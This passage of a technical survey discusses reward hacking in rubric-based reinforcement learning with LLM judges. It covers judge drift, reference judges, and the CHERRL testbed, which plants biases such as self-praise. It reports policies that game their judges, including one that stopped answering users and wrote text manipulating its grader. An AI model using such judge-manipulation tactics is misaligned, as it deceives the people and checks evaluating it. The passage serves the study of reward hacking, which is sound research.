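| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | −19.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | −8.2 |

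Training made the answers less appropriate according to all three judges, but the scores depend on the judge. If a team graded its early checkpoints with Doubao-lite and its later ones with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would measure a drop of 52 points, nearly half of which would come from switching judges.

Replacing a training judge is worse, because the policy adapts to the judge it trains against. A later team can regrade saved rollouts with a new judge, but that doesn't show what the policy would have learned from that judge.

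The best protection against changes in the judge is to train with an open-weights model, such as the Qwen3.5-27B that Wang and colleagues used, which a team can store with the rest of its data. If the team must use a commercial judge, it can set aside 200 answers before training and have the judge regrade them every day. With 30 criteria per answer, each regrading produces 6,000 verdicts, enough to detect a change of a couple of percentage points in the rate of undeserved credit.

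### Same seed, different run

Fixing the seed fixes the order of the prompts and the random numbers used for sampling, but the arithmetic can still differ between runs. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together, which varies.

Occasionally such a difference changes which token the policy picks, which changes the rest of the answer. The new answer earns a different reward and changes the next update, which affects every later rollout. Some inference servers offer a slower mode that keeps the order of additions fixed, but a team would need it for both the judge and the policy.

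*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained the weighted-sum and ProRubric policies with the same three seeds to study training dynamics. Mean appropriateness fell from 26.0 to 24.3 for the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 35.7 for ProRubric. The paper doesn't isolate the cause. It could be rounding, or it could be the training judge, a commercial model that may have changed between the two rounds or given different verdicts on the same answers.

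A model's output can vary when you repeat a request, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. Wang and colleagues ran a commercial model at temperature 0 as an agent that reads training logs and estimates when gaming began. Its repeated estimates for the same training run varied with a standard deviation of roughly 8 steps. An agent makes many calls in sequence, so small differences can build up, as they do in training.

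Researchers often compare two conditions seed by seed, hoping the shared randomness cancels out. If the same seed doesn't reproduce the same run, little cancels, and it's safer to treat all the runs as independent.

### Code and libraries

Open-source libraries such as verl, TRL and OpenRLHF implement GRPO and let the user supply the reward function. Their default settings differ and change between versions, so a team should publish the library's version and the complete configuration used in the run, not only the settings it changed.

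Wang and colleagues have put the code and environment for CHERRL, their testbed with added biases, in a public repository, so it is the natural starting point for studying reward hacking with a known cause. THUDM's *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which trains search agents with rubric rewards, is a good model for a wider release because it includes the training and evaluation code, the questions with their rubrics, and the models from before and after reinforcement learning. For a study of reward hacking, the most valuable addition is the full set of training rollouts and verdicts, which lets other researchers look for shortcuts that the original team didn't think of.

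### A minimal specification and its cost

A small laboratory could begin with two conditions that differ only in the training judge, one lenient and one accurate, and train three seeds of each. The following specification borrows from the four recipes:

- The policy is Qwen3-4B, and the prompts are a published list from RubricHub's medical part, with 300 held out for evaluation.
- The lenient judge is Qwen3-30B-A3B and the accurate one is GPT-OSS-20B. Both have open weights.
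- The judges use the published grading prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues, with one call per rubric. The reward is the weighted sum divided by the total weight.
- Each of 500 steps uses 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, no KL penalty and a cap of 4,096 tokens.
- A stronger commercial model grades the held-out answers at step 0 and every 25 steps.
- The laboratory publishes the full configuration, the seeds, the checkpoints, and every rollout with its verdicts and explanations.

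The choice of lenient judge needs a short pilot. Qwen3-30B-A3B gives so much undeserved credit that the rollouts in many groups may all get the same score, which would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from those groups. GPT-4o-mini is more likely to produce visible gaming, since two teams have already seen it with that judge, but the laboratory couldn't archive the model.

Each run produces 500 × 64 × 8 = 256,000 rollouts. Mahmoud and colleagues produced about a million in 16 × 36 = 576 H100-hours, or 1,739 per hour, which suggests 147 H100-hours per run. Wang and colleagues report a total of 2,000 hours and at least 14 training runs (eight with the main bonus, two without a bonus and four with other bonus sizes), which gives a similar figure of 143 hours per run. Both comparisons are inexact, because Mahmoud and colleagues used a larger policy with shorter answers, and Wang and colleagues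 used an entirely different setup.

The budget assumes that the reference judge takes 4,000 tokens of input per answer and produces 1,000 tokens of verdicts and explanations. At the prices Yang and colleagues quote for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, grading one answer costs $0.012 + $0.015 = $0.027. Six runs with 20 checkpoints each, plus the shared starting point, make 121 checkpoints. With 300 answers per checkpoint, the judge grades 36,300 answers. The budget also assumes a rental price of $3 per H100-hour and two extra GPUs to serve the training judge.

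| Item | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy training | 6 runs × 147 H100-hours | 883 H100-hours |
| Training judge | 6 runs × 18.4 hours × 2 GPUs | 221 H100-hours |
| Pilots and failed runs | a quarter of the above | 276 H100-hours |
| All GPU time | 1,380 H100-hours × $3 | $4,140 |
| Reference judge | 36,300 answers × $0.027 | $980 |
| Total | | $5,120 |

The 18.4 hours come from dividing 147 H100-hours across eight GPUs. A panel of three reference judges at the same price would bring the total to about $7,100. Storage hardly matters, because 1.5 million rollouts with their verdicts, at about 11 kilobytes each, take up 17 gigabytes.

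If the total cost is too high, the laboratory can evaluate every 50 steps, which saves nearly $500, or start with a smaller policy. Training one seed per condition would save about two thirds of the total, but the laboratory then couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the judges or from variation between runs.

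## What can stand in for true quality

Nobody can observe the true quality of an open-ended answer during training, so every testbed compares the training judge's scores with a substitute. The substitute may be human ratings, another model's scores, scores on different criteria or results on an outside benchmark, and each misses some kinds of gaming.

### A reward model that plays the truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. Finally, they trained a policy against one of these smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

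The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the imitation. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is back to zero at $e \cdot d^*$, about 2.7 times as far out. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By this formula, a policy that peaks at step 200 would be back where it started by about step 540.

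The curve was predictable. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the imitation scores highest, the formula is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger imitations had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

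The gold score in this experiment has no measurement error, because the gold model is right by definition. But the experiment can't show whether people would like the answers, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. Yang and colleagues also call their reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, "gold", but it only estimates how good a medical answer is and can be wrong.

### How closely judges match people

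Human experts are the most natural reference, but they are too slow and expensive to grade every checkpoint, so experimenters use them mostly to check the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on 100 prompts per field, which gave about 3,200 verdicts on individual criteria per field.

Their measure is macro-F1. For each class of verdict, "met" and "not met", the F1 score is

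$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the judge's correct verdicts of that class, $FP$ its wrong ones and $FN$ the ones it missed. Macro-F1 averages the two classes, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. If half the criteria are met and the judge errs equally often in both directions, a macro-F1 of 80 means that one verdict in five differs from the expert's.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
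| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

These figures are in the range of agreement between human graders on similar tasks, so disagreement among experts probably accounts for part of the missing 20 points.

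GPT-OSS-120B agrees with the experts about as well as the panel members do. In the runs where it supplies the reward, the panel therefore provides a second judgment, but the expert labels don't show that this judgment is better. GPT-4o-mini is the only model that the panel clearly outperforms.

However, the experts graded answers from other models rather than from the trained policies, and used different rubrics from those in training. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's agreement with people on one set of answers doesn't establish its accuracy on another. Late in training, a policy may write answers unlike any the experts graded, and the judge's accuracy matters most on those answers.

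The human check in CHERRL comes closer to this because it uses answers from the training runs. Two of the experimenters split 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps between them and graded the answers with the clean judge's rubrics. Wang and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That average doesn't show the direction of the errors or when they occurred. If the judge were always 0.095 too generous, the clean reward's curve would have the right shape. If it were 0.095 too harsh early in training and 0.095 too generous late, the curve would show an improvement of 0.19 that never happened. Averaging the signed errors separately for early and late steps would distinguish these cases, though 24 steps across several runs are few for that.

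Wrong answers can also convince people. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* notes that training a model on human feedback can make people accept more of its wrong answers. Human graders therefore need the time and expertise to check an answer's claims, especially late in a training run.

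### Stronger judges and panels

A stronger judge applying the same rubric can reveal undeserved credit, as it did in Yang and colleagues' runs. They used it only for evaluation because it costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. A stronger judge can't reveal what the rubric omits or mistakes it shares with the training judge.

A panel is meant to reduce the second problem. If three judges each gave a wrong verdict 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong in only

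$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of cases. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would still be wrong in 10%.

Real panels seem closer to the second case. In Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but the unanimous panel did no better than its best member when compared with the experts. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, found that six judges combined only matched the best single judge, because they failed on the same cases.

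Using several model families still helps with biases that differ between them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* lists a preference for a model's own outputs among the known biases of judges, and judges from other families should offset it. It also lists a preference for long answers, which a panel will share if every family has it.

### Changing the criteria

An experimenter can also keep the same judge but have it grade answers on medical criteria that were not rewarded in training. A policy that has become better at medicine should satisfy these held-out criteria too, but if it has only learned to satisfy the training rubrics, its held-out scores should lag behind its scores on those rubrics.

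This test also needs a second judge. None of the evaluation criteria in Yang and colleagues' medical run appeared in the training rubrics, yet the two judges' scores diverged. The policy had learned something that raised GPT-4o-mini's scores regardless of the criterion.

Held-out criteria can also be too similar to the ones that remain. Yang and colleagues removed a random half of the criteria in their science rubrics and compared the verdicts on each removed criterion with those on the most similar remaining one. The average correlation was 0.41. When they grouped criteria with correlated verdicts and removed whole groups, it fell to 0.07. They used only eight prompts, but the result suggests holding out whole groups of related criteria.

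A judge that doesn't see the rubric can catch faults that no criterion covers, such as padding or an invented drug interaction, but it still needs some instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues ask it for marks from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, followed by an overall mark. They also tell it that a short, accurate answer should beat a longer list with several errors. These priorities are reasonable, but the experimenters chose them, and they count against the kind of answer that rubric training tends to produce. Experts checked verdicts on single criteria, not these overall marks, and judges without a rubric can disagree.

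An outside benchmark has different prompts and criteria, and usually a different judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade their medical checkpoints on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. In both runs, the HealthBench score peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, which is good evidence that the panel's curve wasn't specific to that panel.

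A different benchmark might have led to a different conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained two policies to follow instructions, one with a bonus for self-praise and one without. The table shows both policies' scores on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, and on Arena-Hard, a pairwise benchmark.

| Policy | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 |
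| Trained without the bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with the bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The bonus seriously hurt performance on IFBench, but the self-praising policy looks slightly better than either of the others on Arena-Hard. A team that reported only Arena-Hard could conclude that the bonus had not harmed its policy.

### Can a fixed bias explain diverging curves?

No substitute is free of bias, so experimenters need some way to draw conclusions from an imperfect one. Yang and colleagues rely on the argument that a fixed bias can't make the two curves diverge. With $S$ again standing for a faultless judge's score, it runs as follows:

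1. Each judge's average score is $S$ plus that judge's average error.
2. Neither judge's error changes during training.
3. Any change in $S$ therefore moves both scores by the same amount, and the two curves stay parallel.
4. In the medical run, the training judge's score rose after step 240 while the reference judge's fell.
5. So at least one judge's error changed.
6. The reference judge's error did not change.
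7. So $S$ fell, and the training judge's error grew.

Everything up to step 5 is sound. The first premise is true by definition, since the error is whatever separates a judge's score from $S$, and the fourth is an observation. Random error can't explain the pattern, because it makes true quality rise more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed, then choosing answers with a higher proxy score still raises true quality on average. If the two have equal variances, true quality rises half as much as the proxy score.

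The sixth premise is the weak one, and the fixed-bias argument does not support it. The diverging curves prove that at least one judge's error changed during training, so it would be odd to assume that the other's didn't. Yang and colleagues therefore look for other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from the kinds of criteria that the answers failed. In science at step 600, the reference judge found that the ordinary policy met 41.9% of criteria about comparisons, while a policy trained with half the criteria dropped at each step met 55.9%. For criteria that asked for examples, the figures were 59.5% and 63.4%. If Claude Sonnet had simply become harsher towards the ordinary policy's style, the gap would probably be similar for both kinds. The larger gap on comparisons, which require analysis, fits a real decline in content better. The template-like answers late in the run also suggest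 such a decline.

The reference judge's error could change in either direction. If $S$ stays at 50% but the reference judge becomes stricter about a new style of formatting, its score might fall from 50% to 42%, which would be a false alarm. If $S$ falls from 50% to 40% but the policy has found phrases that earn undeserved credit from both judges, the reference score might rise from 50% to 55%, and the decline would look like an improvement.

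The reference score seems more likely to miss a real decline in quality than to show a false one. GRPO reinforces whatever the training judge overrates, and a reference judge with similar weaknesses will often overrate it too. Nothing in training specifically favours features the reference judge underrates. A falling reference score is therefore fairly good evidence of gaming, but a rising one is weaker evidence of improvement.

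### When answers mislead the reference judge too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how far a rising reference score can mislead. They adapted Gao and colleagues' design to current models, using GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge to score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of those scores.

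Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, first wrote out reasoning, having learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Each judge supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps.

Training against judges that didn't reason reproduced Gao and colleagues' curve. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their score from the gold judge eventually fell. Neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall, though the larger judge delayed it. The policies still gamed a 14B judge that had a rubric written by the gold judge for each prompt.

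With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score rose instead, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. In a two-judge testbed, these runs would count as successes.

When the experimenters read the answers, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. It instead wrote text that led the judge to rate its answers highly, and did so consistently in more than 100 examples. The gold judge's instructions already included rules against such manipulation, and several rounds of stricter wording didn't help.

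The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Liu and colleagues tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's. They also tested a second Llama policy there, which had been trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
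| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

Thus, by manipulating the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model came close to o3, then one of the strongest models on the benchmark. The policies based on the two Qwen models did much worse there, so the outcome also depends on the policy.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether a judge from another developer would also have been fooled. Some evidence suggests it might have been. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* describes an experiment by Zhou (2026) on school mathematics, in which the judge accepted a policy's answers more and more often while their accuracy, measured by a rule, stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers.

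A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict any of this. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, multiplied by 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Fell |
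| 8B, reasoning imitated from gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |

The two 4B judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but the gold score rose with one and fell with the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for a high gold score. But a training judge that has learned to reason like the reference judge may also have learned its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits one would also exploit the other. A testbed's reference judge should therefore be one that did not supply labels or reasoning to the training judge.

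The result matters for Mahmoud and colleagues' most encouraging run. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training and GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench, so both scores came from models that Liu and colleagues' policies had learned to mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy may well not have learned anything similar, since it trained for fewer than 500 steps and was judged on each criterion separately. But we can't rule that out from the HealthBench score alone.

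Reading a sample of answers from each checkpoint is the easiest way to catch such gross failures. Detecting subtler changes in the reference judge's error requires experts to grade early and late answers from the same run. Suppose the reference judge wrongly accepts 10% of unmet criteria at the start, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% at the usual 95% confidence level. That takes about 700 expert verdicts on unmet criteria from each end of the run, fewer in total than Mahmoud and colleagues used in either field. Errors within one answer tend to be correlated, so it's better to grade a few criteria from each of several hundred answers than every criterion from a few dozen.

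## Adding a known bias to the judge

An experimenter can add a bias to the judge on purpose instead of inferring the judge's biases from an imperfect reference. The experimenter then knows what the bias is and how much each answer gained from it. CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) works this way. Wang and colleagues published it in June 2026 and have since revised the paper.

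The idea is older than rubric rewards. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted biases in a reward model by adding doctored comparisons to its training data. In these, the preferred answer contained a list or bold text and the rejected one did not. They then tested the reward model on pairs of answers that were identical except for a list. After training on data with 0.7% doctored comparisons, it preferred the version with the list 77.5% of the time, up from 51.0%.

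When a reward model favors answers with lists, nobody can tell how many points it gave a particular answer for its list, because the bias is mixed into a single score. CHERRL instead leaves the judge unchanged and adds the bias to its score afterwards.

### Two judgments for every answer

In CHERRL, the policy trains on

$$R = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean reward from an ordinary judge, $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, which is 0.5 in the main experiments. Both judges are copies of Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions, so a gap between $R$ and $J_{\text{clean}}$ can't come from a difference between two models.

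The experimenter logs both terms. The average gap between them, divided by $\alpha$, is the share of answers that earned the bonus. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a gap of 0.2 means that the second judge found the feature in 40% of the answers.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt, and only B praises itself.

| Answer | Clean reward | Advantage without bonus | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
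| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | +1.41 | 0.8 | +0.29 |
| B (praises itself) | 0.6 | 0.00 | 1.1 | +1.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.6 | −0.48 |
| D | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.4 | −1.26 |

B outscores A even though A is the better answer. B and C are equally good, but the update makes B more likely and C less likely only because B praises itself. The policy also learns much less about quality, because the bonus cuts A's advantage to about a fifth of its former value. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a shortcut raises the total reward as long as it lowers the clean reward by less than 0.5. B would still have outscored A if B's clean reward had been 0.31.

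Once every answer in the group contains self-praise, the bonus cancels out and only differences in clean reward affect the update, so training can again push the policy to improve. A laboratory that reproduces CHERRL should continue some runs well past this point to find out whether the damage lasts.

### Four biases and two datasets

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either HealthBench or VerInstruct. Each run used one of four biases from a published classification of judge biases, for a total of eight settings. They also trained a control policy on each dataset without any bonus.

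- The word-choice bonus rewarded "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, and closings such as "feel free to ask" on HealthBench.
- The tone bonus rewarded blessings and warm, reassuring closings.
- The self-praise bonus rewarded statements that the answer was good or had met the user's request.
- The format bonus rewarded a rigid structure. On VerInstruct, this was an answer built in three parts, for example under exactly three headers.

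Self-praise is probably the most realistic of these. Liu and colleagues found it in the answers of policies that had learned to mislead their judges, even though nobody had added a bonus for it.

Two of the eight settings, the word-choice and tone bonuses on HealthBench, reward nearly the same behaviour because "Feel free to ask" is itself a warm closing. The word-choice bonus also targets different words on the two datasets, so comparing those two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

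### Six runs with gaming and two without

The table shows the training step at which gaming began, according to Wang and colleagues' dating rule.

| Bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word choice | 116 | 91 |
| Tone | no gaming | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Format | 301 | no gaming |

In the six runs with gaming, the reward kept climbing after this step while the clean reward levelled off or fell. In all of these runs except the one with the format bonus, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. In the two runs without gaming, the reward and the clean reward stayed close throughout.

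Wang and colleagues suggest that the missing behaviours were too rare for the policy to discover. Few answers to VerInstruct's instructions end with a blessing, and few answers to complex medical questions follow a rigid template. The explanation is plausible because GRPO can only reinforce what the policy writes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in verifiers and judges, also cites the CHERRL results as evidence that exploitation depends on how easily a policy discovers a flaw.

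However, Wang and colleagues present rarity as a conjectured explanation and didn't test it. They also expect the policy to find both shortcuts in much longer runs, so the finding of no gaming applies only to the number of steps they trained for.

A first test would take little compute: have the second judge grade a few thousand answers from the untrained policy and count how many already earn the bonus. If one VerInstruct answer in a thousand ends with a blessing, only 1.6% of 16-rollout groups will contain at least one. If one in ten does, 81% of groups will, and rarity can't be the explanation.

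A stronger test would change only how often the policy ends its answers with blessings. The experimenter could fine-tune the policy on a small number of answers that end this way, as Lyu and colleagues did with their own shortcuts, then repeat the run. If gaming still didn't appear, there would have to be another cause. For instance, the second judge might be rejecting most of the blessings.

### What gaming cost

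The table shows how the policies trained on VerInstruct did on three outside benchmarks. IFBench is closest to the training task, and WritingBench tests writing in general.

| Policy | IFBench (strict) | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No bonus (control) | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Word-choice bonus | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
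| Format bonus | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

All three policies that learned a shortcut got worse at following instructions on IFBench, while the control improved slightly. The self-praising policy ended 9.6 points below the control. This is the paper's best evidence of damage, because IFBench's instructions can be checked by rule, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

Some of the drop may be mechanical, because if an instruction limits an answer to 50 words or fixes its last sentence, one added sentence of self-praise can break it, however good the rest is. Benchmarks of this type often have a looser score too, which checks the answer again without its first or last line. A reproduction should report both scores. If the loose score barely falls, the policy can still follow the instructions and is only adding a sentence that breaks them. The user gets a worse answer either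 way, but this problem is probably easier to fix than a lost ability to follow instructions.

On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the control 47.4. The three policies that learned a shortcut scored 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1. The lowest of these is 11.3 points below the control and 6.7 points below the untrained model.

The control also helps separate the effects of gaming from other effects of training. The two HealthBench policies that lost least scored 4.0 on WritingBench, down from 4.5 before training. The control scored 4.1, so most of that decline comes from training on medical conversations, not from gaming. On VerInstruct, the control scored 4.4 and the other policies scored 3.9 or 4.0, so the bonus is the likelier cause of their decline.

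All these scores come from single runs. If their standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 points, as it was for the medical scores in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance is then unlikely to explain the gaps of 9.6 and 11.3 points, but it could easily explain the word-choice policy's loss of 3.0 points on HealthBench.

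### Arena-Hard as a check on gaming

Four of the six policies that learned a shortcut scored within one point of the untrained model on Arena-Hard. The largest drop among the other four trained policies was 3.3 points, and one of those four was the VerInstruct control, which had learned no shortcut. An experimenter couldn't tell from these scores alone which policies had gamed their reward.

Wang and colleagues' suspicion that Arena-Hard's grader likes the learned patterns fits other work, which shows that graders of this type are easy to please in the wrong way:

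- *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto for a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. The experimenters had crafted that answer without access to the benchmark's questions.
- Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed in a single feature. It preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of cases and the version with an affirmative tone in 88.75%, where an unbiased judge would be near 50%.
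- One of Liu and colleagues' policies wrote extra requirements into its answers and then met them. GPT-4.1, grading Arena-Hard, tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own and to mark down the competing answer for ignoring them.

None of this proves that the grader rewarded the CHERRL shortcuts in particular. To check, an experimenter could delete the self-praise from the policy's Arena-Hard answers and have the grader compare the edited answers with the originals.

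Another explanation is that the Arena-Hard score was already close to its minimum. A score near 10 means that the policy loses about nine in ten comparisons with the baseline model, so its answers could get considerably worse without much effect on the score. The benchmark would be more informative for a stronger policy, or with a weaker baseline that the untrained policy beats about half the time.

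### Does the clean judge have biases too?

Planting a bias in the judge gives an experiment a known cause. When a policy games an ordinary judge, its answers may become longer, more confident and more heavily formatted all at once, and it's hard to tell which change earned the extra credit. In CHERRL, the run with a bonus differs from the control only in that bonus. Because the experimenters know what they planted and have a separate quality signal at every step, they can also test methods for detecting gaming, such as Wang and colleagues' log-reading agent.

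The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the clean judge is unbiased, because its own biases may overlap with the planted one. Suppose the clean judge adds 0.05 to the score of answers that contain self-praise. If the share of such answers grows from 10% to 90%, the average clean reward rises by 0.04, which would hide a real decline of the same size.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that this can happen. They compared policies trained with biased reward models to one trained with a baseline reward model, which was trained without the doctored comparisons. The baseline model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time, and the policy trained with it also used more bold text and lists than before training.

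Wang and colleagues answer this objection with a comparison to human grades, but an average error can't show whether the clean judge favours self-praise. Two additions to the design would address that.

The second judge can also run during the control, with $\alpha$ set to zero. It then has no effect on training but records how common the feature becomes without a bonus. If self-praise spreads anyway, the clean judge is probably rewarding it.

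Second, the experimenter can take a few hundred self-praising answers, delete the self-praise and have the clean judge grade both versions. The average difference in score estimates the bonus that the clean judge already gives for self-praise. Zhang and colleagues used 200 such pairs for each feature they tested. A difference close to zero would make the clean reward much more credible for that bias, but not for others.

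### How real biases differ from a fixed bonus

A bonus of 0.5 is very large. To match it on a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, a real judge would have to credit 15 unmet criteria because of one sentence of self-praise. The gap between the two judges in Yang and colleagues' medical run widened by 15 points over all of training, less than a third of this bonus. Wang and colleagues repeated two of their settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and gaming appeared each time. But even 0.3 equals nine criteria out of 30, so these runs don't show what a policy would do with a small bias.

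The fixed bonus also creates different incentives. A real judge's leniency applies to individual criteria, so it can only raise the score where a criterion is unmet. Suppose self-praise makes a judge accept a fifth of the unmet criteria it would otherwise reject. An answer that meets 40% of its rubric gains 0.12, while an answer that meets 90% gains only 0.02, so the incentive for self-praise shrinks as the policy improves. In CHERRL, both answers gain 0.5, and self-praise raises the score of even a perfect answer.

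A yes-or-no bonus is also the same for one sentence of self-praise as for ten. CHERRL therefore gives a policy little incentive to add more praise, unless the second judge sometimes misses a single sentence and more obvious praise earns the bonus more reliably. A judge biased toward long answers, by contrast, may reward every added paragraph, so the policy can keep making its answers longer and worse.

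Wang and colleagues chose the simple bonus to study one bias clearly. Two easy changes would make it more realistic. The second judge could return a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of sentences that praise the answer. The experimenter could also imitate leniency by multiplying the bonus by $1 - J_{\text{clean}}$, so that an answer gains in proportion to what it is missing. With a factor of 0.2, this reproduces the gains of 0.12 and 0.02 above. Both versions keep the clean reward separate from the bonus.

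Neither version would show which of an unmodified judge's existing flaws a policy will exploit, a limitation that Lyu and colleagues point out in studies with planted biases, including CHERRL. CHERRL can show what happens once a judge rewards a certain behaviour, but the experimenters chose to reward it and decided by how much. Gaming in six out of eight settings is therefore not an estimate of how often rubric training goes wrong in practice.

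### Several biases, other policies

Real judges have many biases at once, and they may interact. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences for bold text and for lists in the same reward model. The preference for bold text tended to dominate when they added equal amounts of data for both, so they used twice as much data for lists. The resulting model preferred bold text in 83.0% of cases and lists in 80.0%.

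Wang and colleagues say that their design extends to several biases, and they leave combinations to future work. The reward would simply have two bonus terms:

$$R = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha_1 b_1 + \alpha_2 b_2$$

Word choice and self-praise on VerInstruct would be a good pair to start with, because word choice took hold at step 116 and self-praise at step 478. The early shortcut might delay the late one by dominating the differences in reward within each group. It might instead speed up the late one, if a policy that already writes "this will empower you" needs to change only slightly to start praising its answer. An experiment would need four conditions: no bonus, each bonus alone, and both together. With three seeds per condition and roughly 143 H100-hours per run, as implied by CHERRL's total budget, it would take about 1,700 H100-hours, or $5,100 at $3 per hour.

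All the published runs use Qwen3-4B as the policy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to limited compute and encourage others to try more models. The choice of policy could change the results considerably, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. If a laboratory can run only one extension of CHERRL, repeating the self-praise and control runs with a policy from another model family would probably be more informative than adding a fifth bias.

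## Testbeds where correctness can be checked by rule

CHERRL records which answers earned the planted bonus, but its measure of quality is still a judge's opinion. Other testbeds use tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right, which excludes open-ended answers. The experimenter plants a flaw in the reward, hides the correct check from the policy, and counts the answers that earn the reward without being right.

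### A puzzle with an editable test

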